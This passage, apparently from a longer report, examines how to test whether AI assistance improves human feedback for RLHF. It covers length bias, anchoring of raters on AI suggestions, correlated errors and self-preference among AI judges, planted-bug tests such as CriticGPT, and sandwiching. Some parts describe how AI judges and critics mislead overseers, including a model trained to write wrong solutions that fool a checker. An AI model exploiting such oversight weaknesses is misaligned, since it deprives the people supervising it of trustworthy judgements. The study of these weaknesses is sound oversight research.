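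Singhal and colleagues tried a related remedy on training data. They removed comparisons until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each size of length gap. The results varied widely:

- For the open-ended questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little apart from length.
- For technical questions, the balanced data led to a model with shorter answers, which AI judges preferred to the standard model's 57% of the time.
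- For machine-generated conversations, the correlation between reward and length hardly fell, from 0.67 to 0.62.

Statistical adjustment keeps all the comparisons. The tester fits the log-odds model to the votes and reports *a*, the advantage that remains when style is equal. Suppose assisted critiques win 60.4% of the time, a log odds of 0.42, and are one unit longer on average. If second raters reward length as strongly as the users in Miroyan and colleagues' study did, with a coefficient of 0.334, about 0.09 is left for everything else, which corresponds to a win rate of 52%.

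If assisted critiques were longer because they described more real bugs, the length-adjusted 52% would be too low, because the adjustment would remove part of the benefit the test is meant to measure. If the extra length was padding, the unadjusted 60.4% would be too high. The votes can't show why the critiques were longer, but counting the verified bugs in each one can help. The adjustment also needs plenty of pairs in which the assisted critique is shorter, since otherwise the model can't separate the effect of length from the effect of assistance.

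Style may sway votes even when adjusting for it barely changes a large chatbot ranking. In a French chatbot arena with 116 models, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.985 between rankings with and without an adjustment for formatting. But one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, which corresponds to a 54.3% win rate between two otherwise equal answers. An effect of this size makes little difference to a ranking that ranges from very weak to very strong models. In a test with only two sides and a result of, say, 60% to 40%, it could account for a large part of the apparent advantage.

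## Second raters influenced by the same AI

A second rater can't catch a first rater's mistake if they make the same one. If an AI model influenced the first rater, and the second rater uses the same model or is itself an AI model, both may repeat the first model's mistakes.

### How a suggestion pulls a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to move towards an answer they have already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an uninformative number can bias a later estimate. When an assistant has already filled in the form, a contractor may check only whether the comments on the screen are acceptable, instead of looking for what is wrong with the program.

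In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured anchoring in grammatical analysis, where people often create labels by correcting the output of a program called a parser. For each word in a sentence, the parser or annotator gives its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two words. In "you need help", for example, "you" depends on "need" as its subject.

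Five experienced student annotators worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four jobs. One student annotated the sentence from scratch, a second corrected that annotation, a third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG. The correctors didn't know whether they were correcting a person or a program. The corrections gave three sets of labels, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set. A parser got a word right if its output matched the labels on both which other word that word depends on and the relation between the two.

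| Labels used as the right answers | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation, corrected | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers did equally well against the human-based labels, but Turbo scored 4.3 points higher than RBG on labels made from Turbo's output and 3.5 points lower on labels made from RBG's. The sentences were the same, so at least one set of labels must be biased toward the parser it started from. Each parser also scored 2 to 3 points higher on labels made from the other parser's output than on the human-based labels, which suggests that the parsers shared some tendencies that the correctors left in place.

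Where the sets of labels differed, the fifth student then ranked the alternatives without knowing their sources. Judges preferred the unassisted, human-based labels to the parser-based ones between 57% and 64% of the time, depending on the parser and the kind of label. The preference rose to between 74% and 85% when a corrector had approved a label that only one parser had produced, but was only 52% to 58% when both parsers had produced it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people correct the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch.

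The human-based labels had the advantage of two people's work, while each parser-based set had only one person's. In an earlier experiment without the extra reviewer, Mitchell Marcus and colleagues (1993) found that correcting a program's part-of-speech labels gave better results than labeling from scratch. They also measured quality differently, so the extra reviewer may not explain the whole difference in results. Their annotators agreed with each other 96.5% of the time when correcting the program and 92.8% when working from scratch. Some of the extra agreement may have come from correcting the same program's labels.

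### Labels that come to resemble the assistant's

Anchoring can have a larger effect when several answers are defensible. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label quotations from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccination in New York. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

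Of the labels that GPT-4 suggested, 40% had majority support among unassisted annotators. When annotators could see the suggestions, between 81% and 87% did, depending on how the researchers presented them. Annotators accepted most of the suggestions even when the researchers told them that the suggestions came from AI. Just 8% of GPT-4's labels had the support of all five annotators when they worked without help, compared with 38% when the form already had the labels highlighted. People who saw suggestions were no faster, but they generally felt more confident.

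The researchers then used the labels to grade GPT-4. Their measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against those that annotators had made with its help, even though its suggestions were the same. A developer who had only the assisted labels would have thought the model was much better at the task.

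The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. Unassisted annotators applied the label for basing vaccine decisions on data to 4 of the 200 quotations, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19.

This doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, and agreement between people was only low to medium in a preliminary exercise, so GPT-4 may have noticed themes that they missed. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. But the higher agreement isn't evidence of higher quality either, because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

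### Reviewing answers that had been rated "flawless"

In another part of the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues gave second raters AI help. They took ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code, and had a version of CriticGPT critique the answers. If the critique identified a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

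It would be easy to conclude that critiques help people find four times as many serious problems. But the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, and McAleese and colleagues describe no such selection for the 6%. Suppose that contractors working alone would mark down 6 of every 100 "flawless" answers. If the critic flags 25 of the 100, and these include all 6, then contractors would mark down 6/25, or 24%, of the flagged answers without reading any critiques. More generally, the rate to expect among flagged answers without critiques is

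6% × (share of marked-down answers that the critic flags) / (share of all answers that the critic flags)

If the critic flags half of all answers and 80% of those that contractors would mark down, this comes to 9.6%. The critiques would then have raised the rate by 14.4 points. McAleese and colleagues don't report how often the critic flagged a problem, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to selection. They report that contractors were more likely to confirm a problem when the critique had a high reward-model score, so the choice of cases affects the rate.

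Any remaining gap could come from contractors noticing real problems or accepting false ones. They didn't simply defer to the critic, since they confirmed a serious problem in only 24% of flagged cases. But the paper doesn't mention an independent check of those cases, and the contractors who confirmed them had each read an argument that the answer was bad and nothing in its defence.

Showing the critique to a random half of the reviewers of the flagged answers would remove the selection problem. Someone would still have to verify the reported problems, for example by running code or checking facts against a reliable source.

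### AI models that make the same mistakes

Testers may use a model as the second rater because it costs far less than a contractor. That model can repeat the assistant's mistakes even without seeing its critique, because similar models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, using two public leaderboards. On the smaller one, with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average. On the larger one, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

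When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. But choosing models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent this. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

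Kim and colleagues then used some models as judges, treating their answers as the answer key for grading other models. This wrongly gives the graded model a point when it makes the same mistake as the judge, and wrongly denies it a point when it is right and the judge is wrong. For example, if the judge is right on 80% of questions, the graded model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 18%, then the graded model is right and the judge wrong on 2%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, that is 10.8% of all questions. The graded model's measured accuracy is then 60 + 10.8 − 2, or 68.8%, instead of 60%. In the actual data, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated models more accurate than themselves.

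An AI second rater could favour assisted labels for the same reason. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 0.62 but unassisted people's with an F1 of only 0.44. With Llama as the second rater, labels that GPT-4 had influenced would probably have scored higher, even though nobody had shown they were better.

More recent studies suggest that AI judges still share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors overlapped even more among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated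 too. Its data can't separate possible causes such as shared training or unwritten conventions that only the human raters followed.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Simple agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

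κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages over the questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

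The terms p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that each model gives to the right option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent ones would, positive if they agree more and negative if they agree less.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. Independent models with that accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of questions. If these two are both right on 75% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, they agree on 85%, and CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.57.

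The researchers had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to difficult exam questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Much of this correlation arose because models similar to the judge also tended to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

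Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because they couldn't make a model less similar without also making it less capable. A tester can still use the similarity measure to choose a second rater, by giving the assistant and the candidate judges a set of questions with known answers and choosing an accurate judge with low similarity to the assistant. Accuracy and low similarity may conflict, because Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

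### Models that favour their own text

An AI second rater might also prefer text that it or a related model wrote. This bias is hard to measure because a model may choose its own answer when that answer really is better. To correct for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gave its own answer and subtracts a separate "gold" judgement of that answer's quality. The resulting measure of bias is only as accurate as the gold judgements.

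Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measure judges' bias towards their own model family without gold judgements, by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. A judge from each of four families of open models assessed answers from all four families, for a total of 9,312 judgements. When the judge and the answer came from the same family, the judge was a different model from the one that wrote the answer. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 62.0% of the time and the other three judges supported them 54.4% of the time, so the advantage from having a related judge was 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen answers with its average support for other families' answers (46.0%) gives a larger gap of 16 points, because it doesn't account for the other judges also rating Qwen's answers highly. For the Yi family, this second comparison suggests no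 bias, but the first again gives 7.6 points because the other judges rated Yi's answers poorly.

All four families had an advantage, averaging 6.7 points. Familiarity may explain this, since judges found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues don't interpret the reduction as proof of a cause. The judges also picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

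*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such bias in answers from three model families after removing differences in quality. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce. So the bias probably depends on the models and the task, and a tester can't apply one standard correction for it.

Some of what earlier researchers called self-preference may have been uncertainty. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge picks both equally often, it has no special preference for its own. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference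 measured in earlier experiments, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

Some bias remained. On one set of everyday requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supported its own inferior answers 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more than it supported other models' inferior answers. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model supported its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than it supported those of other models.

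The uncertainty explanation shouldn't be very reassuring to a developer choosing a second rater, because a judge that can't solve the problem will often choose the wrong answer whoever wrote it. A family advantage of 7 points would be large compared with CriticGPT's result, where assisted critiques finished 10.4 points above an even split. This advantage might be smaller for assisted critiques, though, because people delete and rewrite some of the model's text.

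### Giving help to the first rater, the second, or both

To find out how much shared AI help affects a preference test, a tester can vary it for both raters:

| | Second rater works alone | Second rater uses the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First rater worked alone | A | B |
| First rater used the assistant | C | D |

If second raters score each piece of feedback separately, each cell has an average score. The apparent benefit of assistance is C − A when second raters are unassisted and D − B when they are assisted. The difference, (D − B) − (C − A), is how much the apparent benefit grows when second raters also have the assistant. If second raters instead compare assisted and unassisted feedback side by side, each column has a single win rate, and the tester can compare the two win rates.

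The feedback has to be identical in both columns, for the same reason that Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed. The tester should collect it first, then randomly assign second raters to work alone or with AI help. Letting raters choose could distort the result. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had already filled in, and those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of them. They sometimes changed correct labels, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

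Blinding is harder in the assisted column, because second raters can easily tell which critique was assisted if they see the comments the first rater started from. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a useful precaution from another labelling project, where annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement. A tester could record the second rater's preference before and after showing the assistant's comments. The first preference is then free of the assistant's influence, but the second may understate that influence because people may be reluctant to change their minds.

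### Why a 13-point gap is ambiguous

Suppose assisted feedback wins 55% of comparisons when second raters work alone and 68% when they use the same assistant as the first raters. With 200 independent comparisons in each group, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap runs from about 4 to 22 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could have at least two very different explanations.

The assistant may have made second raters better at checking. Suppose assisted feedback is truly better on 75% of items. If unassisted second raters pick the better side 60% of the time, the win rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 55%. If the assistant raises their accuracy to 86%, the win rate is 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.14, or 68%. In that case, 68% is closer to the true 75%, and the unassisted second raters missed much of the benefit.

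The other explanation is that both raters made the same error. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 comparisons, the assisted critique is worse because the first rater accepted a false alarm. Unassisted second raters prefer the assisted critique in only 5 of these 20, but second raters who hear the same false alarm from the assistant prefer it in 18. If the assisted critique wins 50 of the other 80 comparisons either way, its totals are again 55 with unassisted second raters and 68 with assisted ones, but here the assistant has made the second raters' judgments worse.

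A third group of second raters could use an assistant from another company. If the win rate fell back to 55%, the first assistant might have been repeating its own errors, or the new one might just be less useful. If the win rate stayed at 68%, both assistants might be helping, or both might be raising the same false alarms, as we would expect from Kim and colleagues' results.

The tester can decide between the explanations by using comparisons where they already know which feedback is better. Both groups of second raters judge these comparisons, and the tester counts how often each group is right. If the assistant improves checking, as in the first explanation, accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. In the second explanation, correct verdicts on the 20 false alarms fall from 15 to 2, so overall accuracy drops by 13 points.

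These comparisons must include cases where the assistant is wrong, in about the same proportion as in real use. If the tester only used bugs that the assistant catches, assisted second raters would probably do better under either explanation, and the false alarms would never appear.

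## Tests in which the right answer is known

A tester can establish the right answer by planting a flaw in the item, asking people who know the subject better or, if the item is a computer program, running it. The tester can then count how often first raters are right with and without AI help, instead of depending on second raters' opinions.

### A flaw planted in a summary

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries. Each summary answered a question about a story or article, such as what its setting was. For each question, the model wrote one summary and a person wrote two, one honest and one misleading. The misleading summary contained a flaw that was meant to be hard to detect, and the person also wrote down what it was.

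Six labellers then worked on each question, so that one person with help and one without reviewed each summary. They had to list as many problems as they could, with no time limit. Labellers with help saw up to eight critiques from the model, starting with those it rated most helpful. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. (The paper's introduction gives the increase as 50%, but 45 is 67% more than 27.) Each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference runs from about 4 to 32 points. Help very probably made labellers better at finding these flaws, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

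The planted flaws matter because the study's other results are ambiguous. When labellers reviewed the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise 78% of the time with help and 54% without, and they gave lower ratings with help. They may have noticed more real problems, or they may have accepted bad suggestions. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. In an earlier trial, labellers listed 0.74 problems per summary without help, 1.06 when they saw four critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. This increase would also occur if labellers adopted some fraction of the critiques they saw, regardless of quality.

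To check for bad suggestions, Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge whether each criticism was valid. The writers accepted 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones. But assisted labellers made more criticisms overall. The number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 and, judging by the acceptance rates, the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Assistance also increased both valid and invalid criticisms in the CriticGPT study.

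### Bugs planted in code

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and to describe the bug as if they had found it during a code review. Other contractors later reviewed the same programs, and raters scored whether each review pointed out the bug.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone. The comparison didn't include contractors who had AI help, whose published results on planted bugs are ratings of how comprehensive their critiques were. Those ratings depend on a rater's opinion of what a critique left out. The count of planted bugs caught is therefore good evidence that the critic could find bugs that people missed, but it doesn't measure how much the critic helped people.

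The researchers also made the bugs harder for the critic. They asked contractors to check that a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although they didn't strictly enforce this. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, the bug passes this check with probability

1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches half the time passes the check 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes 27% of the time. The check therefore removes many of the bugs that are easiest for the critic, but nothing similar removes bugs that are easy for people. This should put the models at a disadvantage, which makes their lead more impressive.

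CriticGPT also had an advantage, because most of its training data came from bugs that contractors had planted in the same way. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike says that a critic tested on the same kind of bugs it trained on will of course do well.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Training on planted flaws can make an assistant worse at finding natural ones. McAleese and colleagues tested a version of CriticGPT without the search step that made its critiques longer. Compared with ChatGPT, it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The researchers think this was partly because it made fewer and more cautious claims and partly because it had received less training. A developer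 who tested it only on planted bugs would have missed this weakness.

An assistant might also detect the edit instead of the error. Suppose a contractor's line has different spacing or variable names from the rest of the program, and the assistant criticises any line that looks out of place. It might catch 90% of planted bugs but 5% of natural ones, because ChatGPT's own bugs match the style of the code around them.

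McAleese and colleagues looked for this problem by training classifiers to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. Small classifiers did poorly and larger ones did better, so the edits left no obvious signs, though they may have left subtle ones. The researchers then took the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. The critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of these, but they should have missed most of them if they had only been spotting edits. A critic also had to explain the bug to get credit, which requires more than noticing an unusual line.

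A more direct check would be to have contractors replace a correct line with an equally correct one in their own style, and then to count how often assisted raters report a bug there. This would also measure false alarms on correct code, which isn't possible with a set containing only faulty programs.

A tester who plants a flaw in an answer knows what the flaw is and also which version is most likely worse. Leike points out that this holds even if the tester doesn't know how good the original was. The tester can therefore show raters both versions and count how often they choose the original, with and without AI help. Choosing between two versions is closer to how people label data for RLHF than listing problems is. The test still requires realistic flaws, which Leike says are difficult to make. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert subtle errors like the ones models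 make naturally, but they left this for later work.

### Sandwiching

When the tester has no planted flaw to check against, experts can provide the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed it into a research plan in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts, and at the end the experts check whether they succeeded.

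Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated research and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would have to get the model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors would then grade the result. The participants are in the same position as anyone supervising a model with more knowledge than they have, except that the doctors can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

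Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. The questions came from two tests: MMLU, which has exam questions on specialist subjects, and QuALITY, which has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

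| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% correct | 48.6% correct |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than people or the model alone. Participants found ways to check the model's claims. For the stories, they asked for a supporting quotation and looked it up. For the exams, they asked the model about each option separately, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether its answers conflicted. Some asked for facts before an answer, and one participant wrote that this made false answers less likely to persist.

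The study had only four participants, who answered 100 questions on each task with the model and another 100 without it. Even if all four always got the same questions right, the 95% interval for the 18-point gain on exam questions would run from about 5 to 31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. Practice is also unlikely to explain it, because everyone worked with the model first and alone afterwards.

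Bowman and colleagues removed a fifth participant from each task's results because these two people scored 84% and 89% without help, which was better than the model, and sandwiching is meant for people who know less than the model. But including them would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, and the researchers acknowledge that removing them makes it harder to notice cases where help is useless. A developer who employs some unusually skilled raters would also need to know how the assistant affects them.

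The experiment was also easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after every question. They could learn which ways of questioning the model worked, whereas people labelling training data usually don't find out whether they were right. Even with this feedback, participants were overconfident. The researchers combined the four participants' answers into a vote weighted by confidence. When the vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. The researchers saw participants accept plausible but false claims that they lacked the knowledge to check.

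### Which forms of help led to over-reliance

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used a more realistic task in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, asked people recruited on Prolific whether each sentence was accurate, and compared their judgments with labels from more careful raters. The assistant was a model that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

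The assistant was better at the task than the people it was meant to help. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, while people without help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which lowers the score of a cautious rater.)

But people were more accurate than the model on sentences where its confidence was low. The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best, which probably raised this figure slightly, but a range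 of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the model alone.

Ten groups of raters then each received a different form of help. When the assistant was unsure about a sentence, it was more likely to be wrong than its raters were.

- When raters saw the assistant's explanation, confidence and verdict, they relied on it too much.
- When they saw only the search results and selected quotations, they benefited when the assistant was right without doing worse when it was wrong.

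With this second kind of help, the accuracy of the combined system rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. A gain of two points across 1,918 sentences means about 38 more correct verdicts. If all 38 came from the same 280 sentences, people's accuracy on those sentences rose by nearly 14 points.

A quotation gives the rater something to check without stating a conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. CriticGPT's pre-filled comments are more like such an explanation than a list of search results, because each one states a conclusion about the code. A tester could compare these comments with suggestions from an assistant that only proposes inputs to try the program on.

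As raters improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them towards a conclusion became harmful. A test on new raters may therefore overstate what experienced contractors would gain. The most useful form of help also differed between the full set of sentences and those the assistant was unsure about, so a tester has to decide which sentences people will see in real use.

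Expert labels can be wrong as well. If many websites make the same false claim, the assistant may repeat it, and the raters and the experts who wrote the labels may believe it. The test would then count their shared mistake as a correct answer.

### An AI model in place of the expert

Experts are expensive, so some researchers replace them with a strong AI model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied how to train a model with as little expert feedback as possible. They used Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert when training a small Qwen model to write short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 when training Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. The study had no human raters, so it doesn't test assisted human feedback, but a tester could also use a strong model in place of an expert to grade that feedback.

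Ye and Benton first trained each small model directly on the expert model's scores and treated the result as the best achievable. They then measured how much of that improvement cheaper methods could recover. Recovering 100% means matching direct training on the expert model's scores. If the expert model, Opus, scored ornate prose too highly, a method could reach 100% by training the small model to write ornately.

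The design assumes that the strong model's scores are accurate enough to stand in for the truth, and that the strong model differs from the weak one roughly as an expert differs from an ordinary rater. The first assumption is hard to check for stories and research plans, which have no answer key. The second is doubtful when both models come from one company, since Kim and colleagues found that such models tend to share mistakes. An assistant related to the strong model could therefore make people appear more accurate by moving them towards errors that the strong model also makes. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their set-up simplifies real expert preferences.

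### Programs that pass or fail

For some programs, a set of tests can establish whether they work without relying on anyone's opinion. McAleese and colleagues used such programs in the part of the CriticGPT project that comes closest to measuring whether people with a critic choose the better answer more often, which is what a developer wants to know.

The problems resembled those in DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of competitive programming tasks. ChatGPT could rarely solve the hardest ones, so the researchers sampled many attempts until they had both a program that passed the tests and one that failed. They showed each pair to contractors from the usual pool, who had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which program was correct. In the assisted condition, contractors also saw a critique of each program.

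Contractors with critiques were right slightly more often on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. McAleese and colleagues call the results "broadly negative", while Leike later called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'" because the error bars were so wide. "Maybe" seems the better description, because a test this noisy could miss a real benefit.

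The preference test in the same project gave a favourable result, but the two tests differed in almost every respect.

| | Preference test | Contest-code test |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | ChatGPT's answers with a bug that someone had already caught | One correct and one incorrect solution to a hard problem |
| Critic | Final CriticGPT, which picked from 28 candidate critiques | An early critic, with one sampled critique |
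| Conditions for people using the critic | Typically about 50 minutes, and could run the code | At most 20 minutes, and could not run the code |
| What the researchers measured | Whether second raters preferred the assisted critique | Whether people chose the correct program |
| Result | Assisted critiques won 60.4% of comparisons | No significant improvement |

### Why the two results might differ

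McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. They needed many attempts to find a working solution but gave the critic only one attempt to find the bug in the other program. If ChatGPT could solve a problem only once in a hundred attempts, a similar model would probably struggle to see what was wrong with a failed solution. Easier problems wouldn't necessarily help, because contractors could then find the right program without the critic's help.

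The critic was also an early version without the search step that later made critiques more comprehensive. The final CriticGPT might have done better, but the researchers don't report trying it on these problems.

Noise can also hide a real benefit. Suppose people choose correctly 70% of the time without help and 75% with it. A tester needs about 1,250 independent judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. If each judgement takes the full 20 minutes, the test requires more than 800 hours of work. A smaller test could easily miss a benefit that would be valuable across millions of labels.

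The most worrying explanation for preference tests is that people can like a critique that doesn't help them decide. A simple model shows how this could happen. Let u be the chance that a person picks the correct program alone. Let h be the chance that the critic convincingly criticises the failing program, and f the chance that it convincingly criticises the passing one, independently of each other. If the person rejects a program when it is the only one with a convincing criticism, and otherwise relies on their own judgement, their accuracy is

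h(1 − f) + [hf + (1 − h)(1 − f)]u

With u = 0.7, h = 0.6 and f = 0.2, accuracy rises from 70% to about 79%. If f is 0.5 instead, accuracy falls to 65%, even though the critic finds just as many real bugs. In general, the critic helps only if

h(1 − f) / [h(1 − f) + f(1 − h)] > u

The left side is how often the critic is right when it makes a convincing case against just one program. A critic that is right in 65% of those cases would help someone who is right 60% of the time without help and harm someone who is right 70% of the time.

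The preference test couldn't reveal this problem because every program in it had a bug, so a false alarm could never lead anyone to reject a correct program. In the contest test, half the programs were correct, and people who couldn't run the code had fewer ways to dismiss a false alarm. Real raters are less trusting than the ones in the model, so the harm would be smaller if they checked the criticism first.

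Before Saunders and colleagues asked people to list flaws in summaries, they ran an experiment that gives some evidence about which explanation is right. Raters chose between two answers, and the researchers treated the verdict of five unassisted people as correct. Critiques written by people made a single rater significantly more accurate, while the model's critiques gave only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. This suggests that raters can use good critiques to make better choices, and that the model's critiques weren't good enough. But comparing raters with five unassisted people can't show whether critiques help with flaws that most people miss, which is where help should matter most.

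Leike's talk describes another OpenAI experiment that did change people's accuracy. The researchers trained a model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. Another model learned to write wrong solutions that would fool the checker. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and they became faster and more accurate as this training continued. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. The experiment shows that researchers can use known answers to detect changes in people's judgement, and that training a model to make its work checkable can improve that judgement. However, the problems were easy, and the experiment didn't test critiques.

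Hard problems and a weak critic are enough to explain the contest result, so it doesn't prove that the preference result was misleading. But the project's favourable results concern critiques, and its one test of the usual RLHF label, a choice between two answers, didn't show a clear benefit.

### Later tests with stronger assistants

Leike hoped that rerunning the contest test with a better model would show a clearer effect. Shi and colleagues later tested the same question more broadly with newer models. Their test included questions about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive, and the right answers came from experts or curated answer keys.

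Raters answered questions alone or with one of two kinds of help. Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers in random order, with short reasons but without its confidence in each. Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet and 64.5% with Gemini.

The small change with Sonnet hides two larger ones that nearly cancel out. The table compares people's accuracy on questions that Sonnet got right and wrong when it answered alone. (The first row follows from the published figures.)

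| | Share of questions | People alone | People with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 65.3% | about 76% | about 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
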